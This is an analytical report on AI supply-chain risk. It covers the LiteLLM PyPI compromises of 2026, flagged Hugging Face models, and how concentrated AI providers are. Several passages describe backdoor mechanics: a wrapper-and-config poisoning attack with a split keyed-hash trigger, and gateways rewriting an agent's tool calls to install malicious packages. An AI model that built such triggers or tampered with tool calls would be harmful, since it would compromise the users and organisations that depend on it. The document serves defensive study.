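People evidently still use models that carry a public warning. But the table doesn't show how many projects were compromised, and a flagged model isn't necessarily malicious. The model with the most references, 976 in 350 projects, is a Hugging Face test model that developers use mainly in automated tests.

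The flagged model most widely used outside testing was a small one that judges whether a text is positive or negative, with more than 655,000 downloads. It appeared in 449 projects and 82 apps, and five projects distributed container images that included it. Other developers had trained 24 new models from it, and only four of those had moved to safetensors. The rest kept the older format, so the weakness may have spread to people who had never heard of the original model.

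Nguyen and colleagues also searched 1,156 Python files from 817 projects for recurring ways of using flagged models. In none of the patterns did a developer check where a model came from or make it safe before loading it. Their method would probably have missed some checks, though, because it kept only the most frequent patterns and discarded most text strings other than the model's name. A pinned commit identifier, for example, would have been discarded. The study is good evidence that such checks are uncommon in public code, but not that they are never made.

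### Clean weights in an altered wrapper

Even if the hospital verifies every weight, its staff never see the model's raw output. A small program called a wrapper turns the user's question into a prompt and formats the answer, using settings from a configuration file. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) describes an attack hidden in these two files, with its trigger split between them.

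The trigger depends on hashes. A hash function turns a text into a short fingerprint that changes whenever the text does. A keyed hash, or HMAC, also requires a secret key, so nobody else can compute the fingerprint. The attacker hides an innocent-looking string, the marker, in the wrapper *W*, and puts two fingerprints in the configuration file:

*a* = HMAC<sub>k</sub>(marker) and *h* = SHA-256(*N*(*W*)).

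Here *k* is the attacker's secret key, SHA-256 is a standard hash function, and *N* removes comments and extra spaces so that cosmetic edits don't affect the result. When the program runs, the wrapper recomputes both fingerprints and changes the model's answer only if both match the stored values. Otherwise, it passes the answer on unchanged.

Someone who reads the configuration file sees two meaningless strings. Any real edit to the wrapper changes *h* and turns the attack off, so a developer who adds a line to investigate strange answers could make them stop. Arif and colleagues also tested triggers in only one of the files, which worked but were easy to detect.

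The attack was run on fifteen models, but that number means little because the wrapper changes the text after the model has finished, so the same code should work with almost any model. The victim's system must have the secret key while it runs, but the attacker can't publish the key with the wrapper without giving it away. Someone who only uploads the two files to a hub therefore has no obvious way to activate them on a stranger's machine. The attack is better suited to a contractor who installs the system and can set the key there, but who would harm only one client at a time.

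### The path from Trivy to LiteLLM

LiteLLM lets a client use more than 100 language models through one format. Many clients install it as a package from PyPI, the public registry of Python software. Wiz's *Three's a Crowd* (2026) reports finding it in 36 per cent of cloud environments.

In March 2026 attackers reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a program that scans software for known weaknesses. LiteLLM's developers used Trivy in their automated release pipeline. A group known as TeamPCP had tampered with Trivy, and PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the malicious LiteLLM releases to a publishing token exposed through it. The token let the attackers upload straight to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's pipeline.

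| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 March | TeamPCP compromises Trivy |
| 24 March, 10:39 | The attackers upload LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI, and soon afterwards 1.82.8 |
| 79 minutes after the upload | PyPI receives the first report of malware from a user |
| 2 hours 32 minutes after the upload | PyPI quarantines the package, which stops further downloads |
| By 16:00 | LiteLLM and PyPI have deleted both versions |
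| 30 March | LiteLLM announces version 1.83.0, made with a rebuilt pipeline |

The date of the Trivy attack comes from HackerNoon, and the upload and deletion times from LiteLLM.

The two versions differed in how they started the malware. In 1.82.7 it was part of the gateway's code, so it ran only when a program loaded that code. Willison (2026), in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*, explains that version 1.82.8 added a file that Python reads every time it starts, so installing the package was enough to trigger the malware. The malware collected cloud credentials, database passwords and any keys stored in a program's settings, encrypted them, and sent them to a web address that contained LiteLLM's name but didn't belong to the company.

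According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), users of its official container image were not affected, because the image specified exact package versions. Clients could also receive LiteLLM without choosing it, since other packages install it automatically. CryptoSlate's *Hackers sneak crypto wallet-stealing code into a popular AI tool* counts 2,337 packages that depend on LiteLLM, 88 per cent of which allowed the malicious versions.

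#### How long clients were exposed

Published figures for the length of the March exposure range from 40 minutes to more than five hours. LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes, and CryptoSlate reports 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* (2026) gives at least two hours, and Red Sky Alliance's *LiteLLM PYTHON* gives about three. LiteLLM advises users to treat any installation between 10:39 and 16:00 as suspect.

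PyPI's figure of 2 hours 32 minutes deserves the most weight, because PyPI imposed the quarantine itself and breaks down the time before it. A quarantine after 40 minutes would have come before the first user report. LiteLLM gives 16:00 as the time by which the packages had been deleted, so it is a cautious limit for people checking their own systems.

The shorter window probably also explains the lower download counts. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) reports more than 40,000 downloads, while PyPI reports more than 119,000. CryptoSlate's count is equivalent to about 1,000 downloads a minute and PyPI's to about 800. These rates are similar, so the counts may cover different lengths of the same attack.

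PyPI estimates from the same data that 40 to 50 per cent of LiteLLM installations took the newest version, so nothing prevented those clients from installing the attacker's upload. The others had pinned an older version and received nothing harmful.

#### From downloads to victims

Download counts are a poor measure of victims because an automated system may fetch the same package many times a day. In August the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive stolen in the March attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that CloudSEK, another security company, put the number of exposed organisations at close to 2,500.

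Both totals estimate exposure rather than count confirmed victims. A company's domain can appear in stolen data because one employee's computer or one supplier's settings file mentioned it. The two totals agree closely, but that doesn't make them much more reliable if the companies that produced them worked from the same stolen data.

LiteLLM was breached through one of its own suppliers, Trivy, and lost a credential that let the attackers reach LiteLLM's users. The communications package Telnyx was compromised in the same way, and its malicious release was available on PyPI for 3 hours 42 minutes. PyPI describes a cycle in which attackers use stolen publishing tokens to compromise more packages, which yield more tokens. How far such an attack spreads depends less on how many clients the first supplier has than on whether some of those clients are also suppliers.

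### The key that stayed valid from May to October

After March, LiteLLM tightened its release process. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* reports that the company issued releases from a private repository, signed its container images, and allowed only an account tied to one laptop in its office to publish. An attacker still got through in October, using a key that the company knew it had exposed.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
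|---|---|
| 27 May | LiteLLM accidentally publishes a settings file containing the master key to an internal system for running agents |
| 10 October | The attacker uses the key to enter that system and takes a GitHub token belonging to an owner of LiteLLM's account |
| 10 October, 22:11–22:12 | The attacker uses the token to steal those of two engineers |
| 21 October, 10:08–11:08 | The attacker switches off protections and points the release pipeline at a lookalike repository |
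| 21 October, 11:39 | The pipeline publishes LiteLLM 1.107.0 to PyPI |
| 21 October, 11:46 | Malicious container images follow |
| 21 October, 12:06 | A researcher at the security company Upwind reports the attack |
| 21 October, 13:23 | PyPI quarantines the release |
| 21 October, 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing or replacing the images |

These times come from The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026). LiteLLM noticed the mistake in May, removed the file from view and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but never revoked the master key. The first GitHub token had no limits on its use, so it gave the attacker control of all the company's repositories. That same week, LiteLLM had relaxed its approval rule to let any two engineers publish a release, so that it could deliver bug fixes faster. The attacker could use tokens stolen from different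 engineers to both start and approve the release.

LiteLLM first suspected that the attacker got the tokens from the logs of a gateway the company had left open to the internet. Two days after the attack, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) attributed the theft to the leaked master key instead. Ankura (2026) notes that nobody has established a link between this attacker and the group behind the March attack.

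#### What the October malware took

As with version 1.82.8 in March, the malware ran whenever Python started, even if the client's program never used LiteLLM. ITmedia's *Pythonを起動するだけで認証情報が盗まれる LiteLLMに混入した悪性コードの正体* reports that the malware also queried LiteLLM's database for the keys the gateway uses to reach model providers. An additional backdoor checked every hour for new code to run, but according to Ankura, researchers saw only test values before GitHub removed the file that controlled it.

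Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, cites Wiz's figure of about 49,000 downloads. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* traces that figure to ClickPy, a source of PyPI download data. The figure does not mean that 49,000 organisations installed the release, and it excludes users who got the malware through a container image. Users of the official image had been safe in March, but in October the tags that many of them use to fetch the current version pointed to the malicious version for more than two and a half hours.

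The download rate was about 470 a minute, well below the March rate, although LiteLLM had become more popular. LiteLLM normally has some 23 million downloads a week, so about a fifth of installations would have fetched the new version, compared with PyPI's estimate of 40 to 50 per cent in March. More clients may have started pinning their versions. But the two attacks happened at different times of day and the counts come from different sources, so part of the apparent improvement could be due to these differences.

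There is firmer evidence that stolen keys reached someone who meant to use them. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models the stolen Amazon credentials gave access to. Criminals who find a working account can run models at the owner's expense, a practice the security industry calls LLMjacking. Martin reports that, as of 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to the release.

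### What a signature proves

To sign a file, a publisher computes its hash and combines it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. A valid signature doesn't show whether the publisher's own systems were secure at the time. LiteLLM says its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version on 21 October, so a client who checked the signature would have found it valid.

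In the March attack, by contrast, the attackers uploaded their files without using the pipeline. PyPI can record which automated process published a package, and a client who expected such a record would have had reason to suspect a package without one. LiteLLM began publishing with these records only after the attack.

| Client's precaution | March release | October release |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a pinned version and checking its hash | Would have kept the malware out | Would have kept the malware out |
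| Waiting three days before installing a new version | Same | Same |
| Requiring a signature or record from the official pipeline | Could have raised the alarm, had LiteLLM already provided one | Would have found a valid signature |
| Comparing the package with the public source code | Would have shown added code | Would have shown added files |

A careful reader of the October build record could have caught the attack. The record named the source as Berri-AI/litellm, but the real repository is BerriAI/litellm, without the hyphen. A person glancing at the record might well miss the difference, but software can compare the names exactly. A signature is therefore useful only if the client has a rule about which source and process it will accept.

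By 15 November LiteLLM had replaced its stored signing key with keyless signing, in which the build process proves its identity and gets a short-lived credential. This leaves no long-lived key to steal, but an attacker who controls the build process could still get a valid signature, as happened in October.

A simpler defense is to wait before installing new releases. PyPI suggests having installation programs ignore any release less than about three days old, and neither malicious release stayed available for three hours. GMO Flatt Security, a Japanese company that sells a service with a three-day delay, says none of its users suffered harm in October. The delay also holds back urgent security fixes, so clients need a way to make exceptions, and an attacker could try to pass off a malicious release as an urgent fix. Waiting three days also doesn't help against malware that goes unnoticed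 for longer.

### Gateways that alter requests and answers

Whoever controls a gateway can change the answers that pass through it, which is especially dangerous for agents. A model directs an agent to act by returning a tool call, structured text that names a tool and supplies its inputs. If the model returns a tool call for the insurer's programming agent to install a package, an attacker who controls the gateway can replace the package's name with that of a malicious one. The agent then installs it with the insurer's permissions.

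Encryption doesn't stop the gateway's operator from altering answers, because the insurer's encrypted connection ends at the gateway. Unless the provider signs its answers and the insurer checks the signatures, the insurer can't tell whether they were altered. Test requests may also miss the tampering, since the operator can alter only a few valuable answers.

An accidental bug in LiteLLM suggests how hard it is to notice altered requests. For six days in July 2026, certain versions moved part of each request to a different position when passing it from Claude Code, a programming agent, to Anthropic's models on Amazon's cloud. The answers remained correct, but the change prevented the provider from reusing stored work on earlier text, and the clients who reported the problem saw their daily spending double or triple. The only symptoms were the higher bills and the caching statistics, neither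 of which would reveal an attacker who changed one answer in a thousand.

#### Attested routers

One defence is to run the gateway in a trusted execution environment, the same protected part of a processor that Yao and colleagues used against tampered sampling code. Before sending anything, the client asks for an attestation, a signed statement that includes a hash of the running code. The signing key is built into the chip. If the hash matches that of a version the client trusts, the client opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected environment. The gateway's operator can still switch the machine off, but can't read the traffic or replace the code without changing the hash.

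The client normally checks the attestation once per connection, so a long connection spreads that overhead over many requests. The processor also has to encrypt the protected memory, which slows the program somewhat. A gateway does little computing compared with the model behind it, so the added delay should usually be small relative to the model's response time. The administrative work may be a greater burden, because every software update changes the hash and each client has to decide whether to accept the new version.

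Attestation shows which code is running, but not whether that code is trustworthy. A gateway running the malicious LiteLLM 1.107.0 could have produced a genuine attestation. Attestation protects clients against a dishonest operator who runs code other than the approved version. Protecting them against a compromised release also requires someone to inspect the code before approving its hash.

### One place for all the keys

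Many clients use a gateway so that they don't have to depend on a single model provider. For availability, this can work very well. Suppose that each provider is unavailable for a share *a* of the time and the gateway for a share *h*, that they fail independently, and that any of *n* providers can do the work. The client then loses service for this share of the time:

1 − (1 − *h*)(1 − *a*<sup>*n*</sup>).

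As an illustration, if each provider fails 1 per cent of the time and the gateway 0.1 per cent, a gateway with three providers reduces the lost time from 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. Nearly all the remaining lost time comes from the gateway, so a fourth provider would hardly help. The shared cooldown list described earlier is one way a gateway can cut clients off from working providers.

The effect on confidentiality is the reverse. Suppose an intruder has a 1 per cent chance each year of breaking into any one provider, and the same chance of breaking into the gateway. If an insurer divides its work among three providers, with a separate connection to each, all its traffic is exposed only if intruders break into all three. The chance of that is one in a million if the break-ins are independent. With a gateway in front of the same three providers, the chance is slightly more than one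 in a hundred, because a single break-in at the gateway exposes everything. Adding providers doesn't reduce that risk, and each one adds another key for the intruder to steal.

Ordinary programming errors also matter more in a gateway that holds many API keys. In 2026 LiteLLM fixed a flaw in its gateway's API key check that could have let an attacker insert commands into its database queries. In March it disclosed that a logging fault could copy users' keys into records that administrators and monitoring systems could read.

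Running the gateway in-house keeps a rental company from seeing the traffic, but it didn't protect anyone from the malicious packages, because everyone who installs LiteLLM gets it from the same developers. Clients can limit the damage by giving each provider key a spending cap and as few permissions as possible, and using credentials that expire quickly.

Connecting to providers directly also relies on software that attackers can tamper with. In May 2026 attackers published a malicious version of the Python library that developers use to reach the models of Mistral, a French AI company. The attack did not affect LiteLLM's users because the gateway contacts Mistral without that library. Malware of the kind found in LiteLLM searches the whole machine for keys, so if an insurer kept the keys for three providers on one server, a single malicious library could steal them all, even with no gateway.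 The insurer would have to keep the keys on separate machines to get the protection that separate connections seem to offer.

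## What concentration means and how to measure it

Concentration is the degree to which clients depend on a few providers. The same market can have high or low concentration depending on whether one measures it by money, clients, requests or the importance of the work. Using several providers protects a client only if those providers are independent of one another, which the number of companies it pays doesn't show.

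### Revenue, clients, requests and critical uses

Revenue reflects prices as much as use. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites a Mozilla report that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, account for 20 per cent of tokens used but only 4 per cent of revenue. If closed models account for the rest, they earn about six times as much per token. A company that serves cheap open models could therefore rank low by revenue and still handle a lot of text.

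Hugging Face is an extreme case. It earns roughly $150 million a year (Estrada, 2026). Yet Nvidia, which has agreed to buy it, says more than 18 million people and 200,000 companies use the platform. Even if those companies supplied all the revenue, they would pay an average of only $750 a year each.

A client count shows how many organisations have some connection to a provider, but not how strong each connection is. Hugging Face (2026) reports that over 30 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, have verified accounts on its hub. In this figure, a bank that once uploaded a demonstration counts the same as one whose servers fetch a model from the hub every time they start.

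Requests are a better guide to how much work depends on a provider, at least for model APIs and gateways. The nearest equivalent on a hub is downloads, but Friedman warns in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* that these measure file retrieval, not the computing done with the files. Automated systems inflate the download count, as they do for LiteLLM, while a hospital that runs a model for years may have downloaded it only once.

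Criticality is how much harm follows if the service stops or gives wrong answers. A hospital that uses a model to sort emergency calls may send far fewer requests than a game studio that generates dialogue, but a failure at the hospital could kill someone. Measuring concentration by criticality would require asking clients what they use each model for and what they would do without it. None of the market figures below measures criticality.

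### The Herfindahl–Hirschman index

Economists often summarise concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares. With *n* providers whose shares are *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>n</sub>,

HHI = *s*<sub>1</sub>² + *s*<sub>2</sub>² + … + *s*<sub>n</sub>².

For four providers with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, this gives

0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30.

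The index is 1 for a single provider and almost 0 for a very large number of tiny ones. Many publications express market shares as percentages instead of fractions, so their scale runs to 10,000 and the same market scores 3,000 rather than 0.3. Dividing 1 by the fractional index gives the number of equal-sized providers that would be just as concentrated, which is about 3.3 here.

Squaring gives large providers extra weight. The leader in this example has 40 per cent of the market but contributes more than half of the index. If the two smallest providers merged, the index would rise by 2 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.04, to 0.34.

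The shares have to add up to 1, but shares of clients can add up to more than that when clients use more than one provider. If every client used both of two providers, each provider would have 100 per cent of the clients and the formula would give a meaningless result of 2. Shares of requests or revenue avoid this problem because each request or dollar goes to only one provider.

A market can be very unequal without being concentrated. Friedman's snapshot of the 3,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in July 2026 gives a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality across a whole group, of about 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1. The leading model had 9.1 per cent of the downloads and the top ten had 24.8 per cent, so the HHI must be below 0.04. The Gini coefficient is high mostly because thousands of the models have few downloads, while the HHI is low because no single model dominates.

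### Nominal and effective suppliers

Suppose the insurer spends the same amount with each of four software vendors: one for summarising claims, one for spotting fraud, one for answering customers and one for searching contracts. The first three send their requests to model X and the fourth sends its to model Y. Both models run in the same cloud.

| Layer | The insurer's suppliers | HHI | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
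|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Four vendors with 25% each | 0.25 | 4 |
| Model | X with 75%, Y with 25% | 0.625 | 1.6 |
| Cloud | One operator with 100% | 1 | 1 |

The insurer has four nominal suppliers, the companies that invoice it. Its effective suppliers are the separate ones that remain after tracing each service back to what it shares with the others. The insurer has one effective supplier at the cloud layer and two at the model layer, though those two are so unequal that the number is closer to one and a half.

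Models that share a supplier don't always fail together. A cloud operator has many data centres, and if X and Y run in different ones, a fire at one would leave the model at the other working. Sharing a cloud operator matters more if an intruder gets credentials that work in all its data centres.

The insurer may find it hard to fill in the lower two rows. According to Nguyen and colleagues, a survey by Huang and colleagues found that model dependencies are often implicit and poorly tracked. A vendor can also switch models without the insurer noticing, so an accurate table may be out of date within months.

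Model hubs have the same gap between nominal and effective suppliers. Many accounts upload other developers' models after training them further or compressing them to run on smaller machines. Constellation Research quotes a Hugging Face report that counts 151,448 such derivatives of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The third-largest source of derivatives is Unsloth, an account that mostly repackages other developers' models, often Qwen. A client that uses models from three accounts may therefore depend on one developer for all three, and tracing each model back one step might not reveal this.

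However, the number of derivatives is a poor measure of the number of clients. theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* reports that about 86 per cent of models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) points out that a download of an adapted model can validly be counted towards either the developer who adapted it or the developer of the base model. For supply-chain attacks, the better choice depends on the stage at which the attacker tampers with the model. The repackager's share matters if he replaces a repackaged file, while the base developer's share matters if he poisons the base model before anyone adapts it, to the extent that the poisoning survives the adaptation.

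### Model APIs

Good figures are hardest to find for model APIs. Mozilla's split between open and closed models roughly matches earlier work cited by Longpre and colleagues, in which closed models had 80 per cent of usage and 95 per cent of revenue. The figures are so close that they may come from the same data. Mozilla and the Open Source Initiative also both campaign for openness. The Initiative argues that maintainers of widely used models may lack resources, which is consistent with those models earning little.

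Even if the split is accurate, it doesn't show how concentrated the providers are. Three closed providers sharing the 80 per cent equally would contribute 0.21 to the HHI, while one provider with all of it would contribute 0.64. None of these sources is a regulator, and none gives the share of requests that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google handles.

OpenRouter, a commercial gateway, publishes rankings of the models its clients use. Longpre and colleagues considered this data but decided against using it, because OpenRouter offers a limited choice of models to a limited group of users, and its figures over-represent models that have no API elsewhere. For example, a developer with a direct contract with OpenAI has no need to use OpenRouter, so the rankings wouldn't count that developer's requests.

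Shares counted by model would also differ from shares counted by provider, because some clients reach OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud. Their requests depend on the same weights as requests sent directly to OpenAI, but an intruder in OpenAI's serving system would not automatically control Microsoft's.

### Model hubs

The data on hubs is much better because Hugging Face counts downloads. *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* (Bourdois, 2025), a post on the hub's community blog, found that 50 companies, universities, individuals and other groups accounted for 80.22 per cent of about 45.4 billion downloads up to 1 October 2025. Google came first and Meta second.

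Most of those downloads were of small models. Where the size was known, 92.48 per cent of the 50 entities' downloads were of models with fewer than a billion weights, and 40 per cent were of models with fewer than 100 million. Encoders, which turn text into numbers for searching or sorting, made up more than 45 per cent. The kind of model behind chatbots made up 9.5 per cent. Concentration on the hub is therefore mainly in small tools that sit inside other software. In August 2026, theCUBE Research similarly put models with fewer than a billion weights at 83 per cent of all-time downloads, among models that declare a size.

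#### How the count changes the ranking

Some users download a model repeatedly just to raise its count, according to AI World, a site that charts the industry. Longpre and colleagues, four of whom work at Hugging Face, had access to internal records and counted at most one download per user per day. This left 2.2 billion downloads from June 2020 to August 2025, about a twentieth of Bourdois' total. For one ranking, they also counted only models created within the previous year, because old software keeps fetching old models without using them. The automated tests for vLLM, for example, download a small model from Meta.

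| Developer | Rank by all downloads (Bourdois) | Rank by daily users, models up to a year old (Longpre and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 1 | Not in the top ten |
| Meta | 2 | Not in the top ten |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 12 | 4, with 4.6% |
| LM Studio's community | 35 | 1, with 16.4% |
| DeepSeek | 42 | 2, with 9.6% |

The age limit accounts for much of the difference. BERT, an encoder from 2018, made up 64 per cent of Google's downloads in Bourdois' count, and the right-hand column excludes it. Both rankings are valid, but they measure different things. An attacker who tampered with BERT might reach many old systems that nobody watches closely, while one who tampered with LM Studio's files would reach people trying out new models.

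LM Studio's community account mostly repackages other developers' models, so its 16.4 per cent share is nominal. It and two similar accounts together had over 22 per cent of recent downloads.

The squared shares of the top ten developers in the right-hand ranking add up to 0.046, and the smaller developers can add at most about 0.01, so the HHI is between 0.046 and 0.057. This is much lower than the figure of about 0.3 that Longpre and colleagues give for developers in the early years of the data, when Google, Meta and OpenAI dominated. (Their wording seems to assign 0.3 to countries and 0.6 to developers, but these must be reversed, because the United States had over 60 per cent of downloads and would alone have contributed more than 0.36 to the country index.) They found that concentration began to rise again in 2025, as DeepSeek and Qwen gained users.

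Hugging Face's spring report is probably wrong that the 200 most downloaded models account for 49.6 per cent of all downloads. In the study by Longpre and colleagues, which the report uses for several of its charts, 2,875 models account for that percentage, sampled from the top 200 of each week over five years.

#### Developers on a hub and the hub itself

All these numbers describe the developers who publish on Hugging Face. If an intruder gets into the hub's own systems, the division of downloads among those developers makes no difference, because one company stores and delivers all the files. Hugging Face's share among hubs matters instead, but none of these studies measures it. Longpre and colleagues call Hugging Face the primary global platform for sharing open-weight models, which is probably right except in China, where Bourdois notes that the site is not accessible.

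### Clouds, chips and serving software

Nvidia has more than half of the market for data-centre GPUs, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026). PYMNTS's *Nvidia's $700 Million Buyout of Run:ai Gets EU Approval, Deal Finalized* reports a share of 80 per cent of the GPU sector, in connection with a European merger review in 2024. Because 80 per cent is also more than half, the two figures don't show that Nvidia's share has fallen. A share of more than half adds more than 0.25 to the HHI, and a share of 80 per cent adds 0.64. Both figures leave out processors that aren't GPUs, such as those Google designs with Broadcom, so Nvidia's share of all AI computing is likely to be lower.

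Depending on a chip supplier also differs from depending on a model API. The insurer's requests run on chips that Nvidia has already sold, and Nvidia has no routine need to see those requests. Its market share matters more for the supply of new chips and for any flaw common to all its chips or their software.

For clouds, the relevant number is each operator's share of the computing that runs models for clients, but none of these sources gives it. An operator's share of the general cloud market would be a poor substitute, because that market includes websites, databases and storage unrelated to models.

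Concentration in serving software is equally hard to measure. theCUBE Research reports that repositories declaring support for GGUF, a file format for running compressed models on ordinary computers, grew by 464 per cent, compared with about 16 per cent for those associated with Transformers and PEFT, two of Hugging Face's software libraries. These growth rates don't show what share of repositories each group holds. A group of 1,000 repositories would gain 4,640 at the first rate, while a group of 100,000 would gain 16,000 at the second. The figures also count uploaded models, so they don't show which software large providers use to run their own.

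### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, about 86 times the hub's annual revenue. Estrada takes the price as a sign that Nvidia values the hub's position at the centre of open-source AI more than its present business. Hugging Face had earlier turned down $500 million from Nvidia, reportedly because it didn't want a single dominant investor (Fortune, 2026). Fortune also reports that Stripe, a payments company, bought OpenRouter for more than $7 billion.

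Nvidia expects its purchase of Hugging Face to close in the first half of 2027, and US Department of Justice officials have asked whether it would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to unnamed sources in NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Such questions are common in merger reviews and may not lead to any action.

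The purchase would barely change the HHI of any layer, because Nvidia and Hugging Face mostly do different things and their market shares wouldn't combine as those of two merging hubs would. But a hospital that runs models from the hub on Nvidia's chips would depend on one company for both. Switching to OpenAI's or Anthropic's API would not make the hospital entirely independent of Nvidia, which has invested in both companies.

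Common ownership creates less shared risk than common infrastructure. If Nvidia keeps Hugging Face's accounts, servers and staff permissions separate from its own, an intruder in one company would gain little access to the other. If it merges them, a stolen administrator's password might work in both, even though neither company's market share would have changed.

Nvidia has promised that the hub will stay open to every model builder and that developers won't have to use its chips. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) points out that, as the owner, Nvidia would still see which models are trending and which datasets customers download. This is a commercial advantage, not an attack, but one more company would hold records of what the hub's clients are working on.

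## The argument that concentration multiplies reach

Many people who worry about AI providers argue that dependence on a few of them lets one attack harm far more clients than it otherwise could. That conclusion rests on four premises:

1. When an attacker compromises a provider, the harm passes through to most of its clients.
2. A provider with a larger share of the market has more clients to harm.
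3. Large providers are not so much safer than small ones that this cancels out their extra clients.
4. Clients can't get away before the harm reaches them.

The premise about market share is almost a matter of arithmetic if share is measured by number of clients rather than revenue. The other premises are factual claims about attackers, providers and clients, and evidence could contradict any of them.

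### The 2003 report on Microsoft

The best-known version of the argument long predates hosted AI models. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued that Microsoft had turned the world's computers into a monoculture, the farming term for land planted with a single crop. Windows made up 94 per cent of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. An attacker writing a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next, therefore had to guess very little about the computers it would reach. Two worms, Nimda and Slammer, had recently spread among Windows machines in this way.

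Geer and his co-authors distinguished redundancy from diversity. A spare computer protects against a random fault, but if it runs the same software as the first machine, a worm that can infect one can infect the other. Only a different kind of system limits the damage. They proposed that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in government or in any critical industry. They also argued that Microsoft made it hard for customers to leave by tying its programs closely together and keeping the connections between them undocumented.

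The report's publisher, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, had raised the same concern during the American antitrust case against Microsoft and later with the European Union. It had taken a side in the dispute, though it says the authors reached their conclusions independently.

The argument needs some changes to apply to AI platforms. Worms exploited a flaw that millions of separately owned computers had in common, whereas an intruder at a model API has to break into only one company and doesn't need anything to spread. The Slammer worm could still spread six months after Microsoft released a patch because many owners hadn't installed it, but the provider of a model API can patch its servers for every client at once.

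### Why most computers escaped the worms

Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 paper, had doubts about its argument by 2010. His *Software Monoculture* says the Storm worm infected between 1 and 10 million of the more than a billion computers it might have reached. That is a pass-through of 1 per cent at most, not far from the 0.3 per cent for break-ins at SolarWinds' Orion customers. He explains that computers with the same operating system still had different firewalls, antivirus programs, settings and patches, and these differences stopped the worm in most places.

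Clients of a model API have much less of this protection. Their firewalls may differ, but their requests all go through the same weights and serving code, so a poisoned model can give them all bad answers. Clients who download models or gateway software are closer to the Windows users, since they choose which version to install and when.

Diversity is also expensive. In Geer and Aucsmith's *Monoculture* (2003), a published exchange, Aucsmith points out that an airline standardises its aircraft because that makes them cheaper to buy, run and maintain, even though one design defect could then ground the whole fleet. Schneier adds that standardising can also help security, because one system that experts have locked down can be safer than two that less expert staff look after.

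Bradner (2004) accepted the logic of the 2003 report but doubted that anyone could act on it. If an organisation used operating systems from ten vendors that shared no code, any one flaw would put only about 10 per cent of its machines at risk, but he thought it would be nearly impossible to find more than three such systems. He called the warnings about monoculture "accurate but irrelevant". The same objection applies to the most capable AI models, which few companies can afford to train. It is weaker for gateways, which are much cheaper to build.

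### The average year and the worst year

A simple model shows what concentration does if nothing else changes. Suppose that 1,000 clients are divided equally among *k* providers and that each client uses only one. Each provider has a 2 per cent chance of being compromised in a given year, independently of the others, and a compromise harms all of its clients. The 2 per cent is an illustration and not an estimate. The expected number of clients harmed in a year is

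*k* × 0.02 × 1,000/*k* = 20.

The *k* cancels out. With fewer providers, each incident harms more clients, but incidents are rarer in exactly the same proportion. What does change is the spread around that average, which the standard deviation measures:

(1,000/*k*) × √(*k* × 0.02 × 0.98) = 140/√*k*.

| Providers | Clients harmed per compromise | Chance of at least one compromise in a year | Average harmed per year | Standard deviation |
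|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 2% | 20 | 140 |
| 2 | 500 | 4% | 20 | 99 |
| 3 | 333 | 6% | 20 | 81 |
| 10 | 100 | 18% | 20 | 44 |

Over fifty years, a single provider would on average suffer one compromise, harming all 1,000 clients, while ten providers would suffer ten between them, each harming 100 clients. The chance that at least half of the clients are harmed in the same year is 2 per cent with one provider and less than one in a million with ten. The figure for ten providers holds only if they fail independently, which a shared weakness would make less likely.

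In this model, concentration therefore multiplies the reach of each successful attack without raising the number of clients harmed over time. A client that relies on one provider has a 2 per cent chance of harm each year regardless of how many competitors the provider has, so it has little selfish reason to care about concentration. A government or a company that insures many of the clients has to care because it faces all the losses at once.

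The model also partly supports Schneier's objection that two systems are little better than one, and that a mixed network is less secure because attackers can exploit a flaw in any part of it. The objection holds for a single organisation that uses both systems. If every client gave all its data to two of the ten providers, each client would have two chances of exposure, and the expected number exposed would rise from 20 to almost 40. But if half of the clients use one provider and half use another, nobody's risk rises and a single attack can reach only half of them. For availability, a second provider also helps the individual client, as in the earlier gateway example.

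### How many others are hit at the same time

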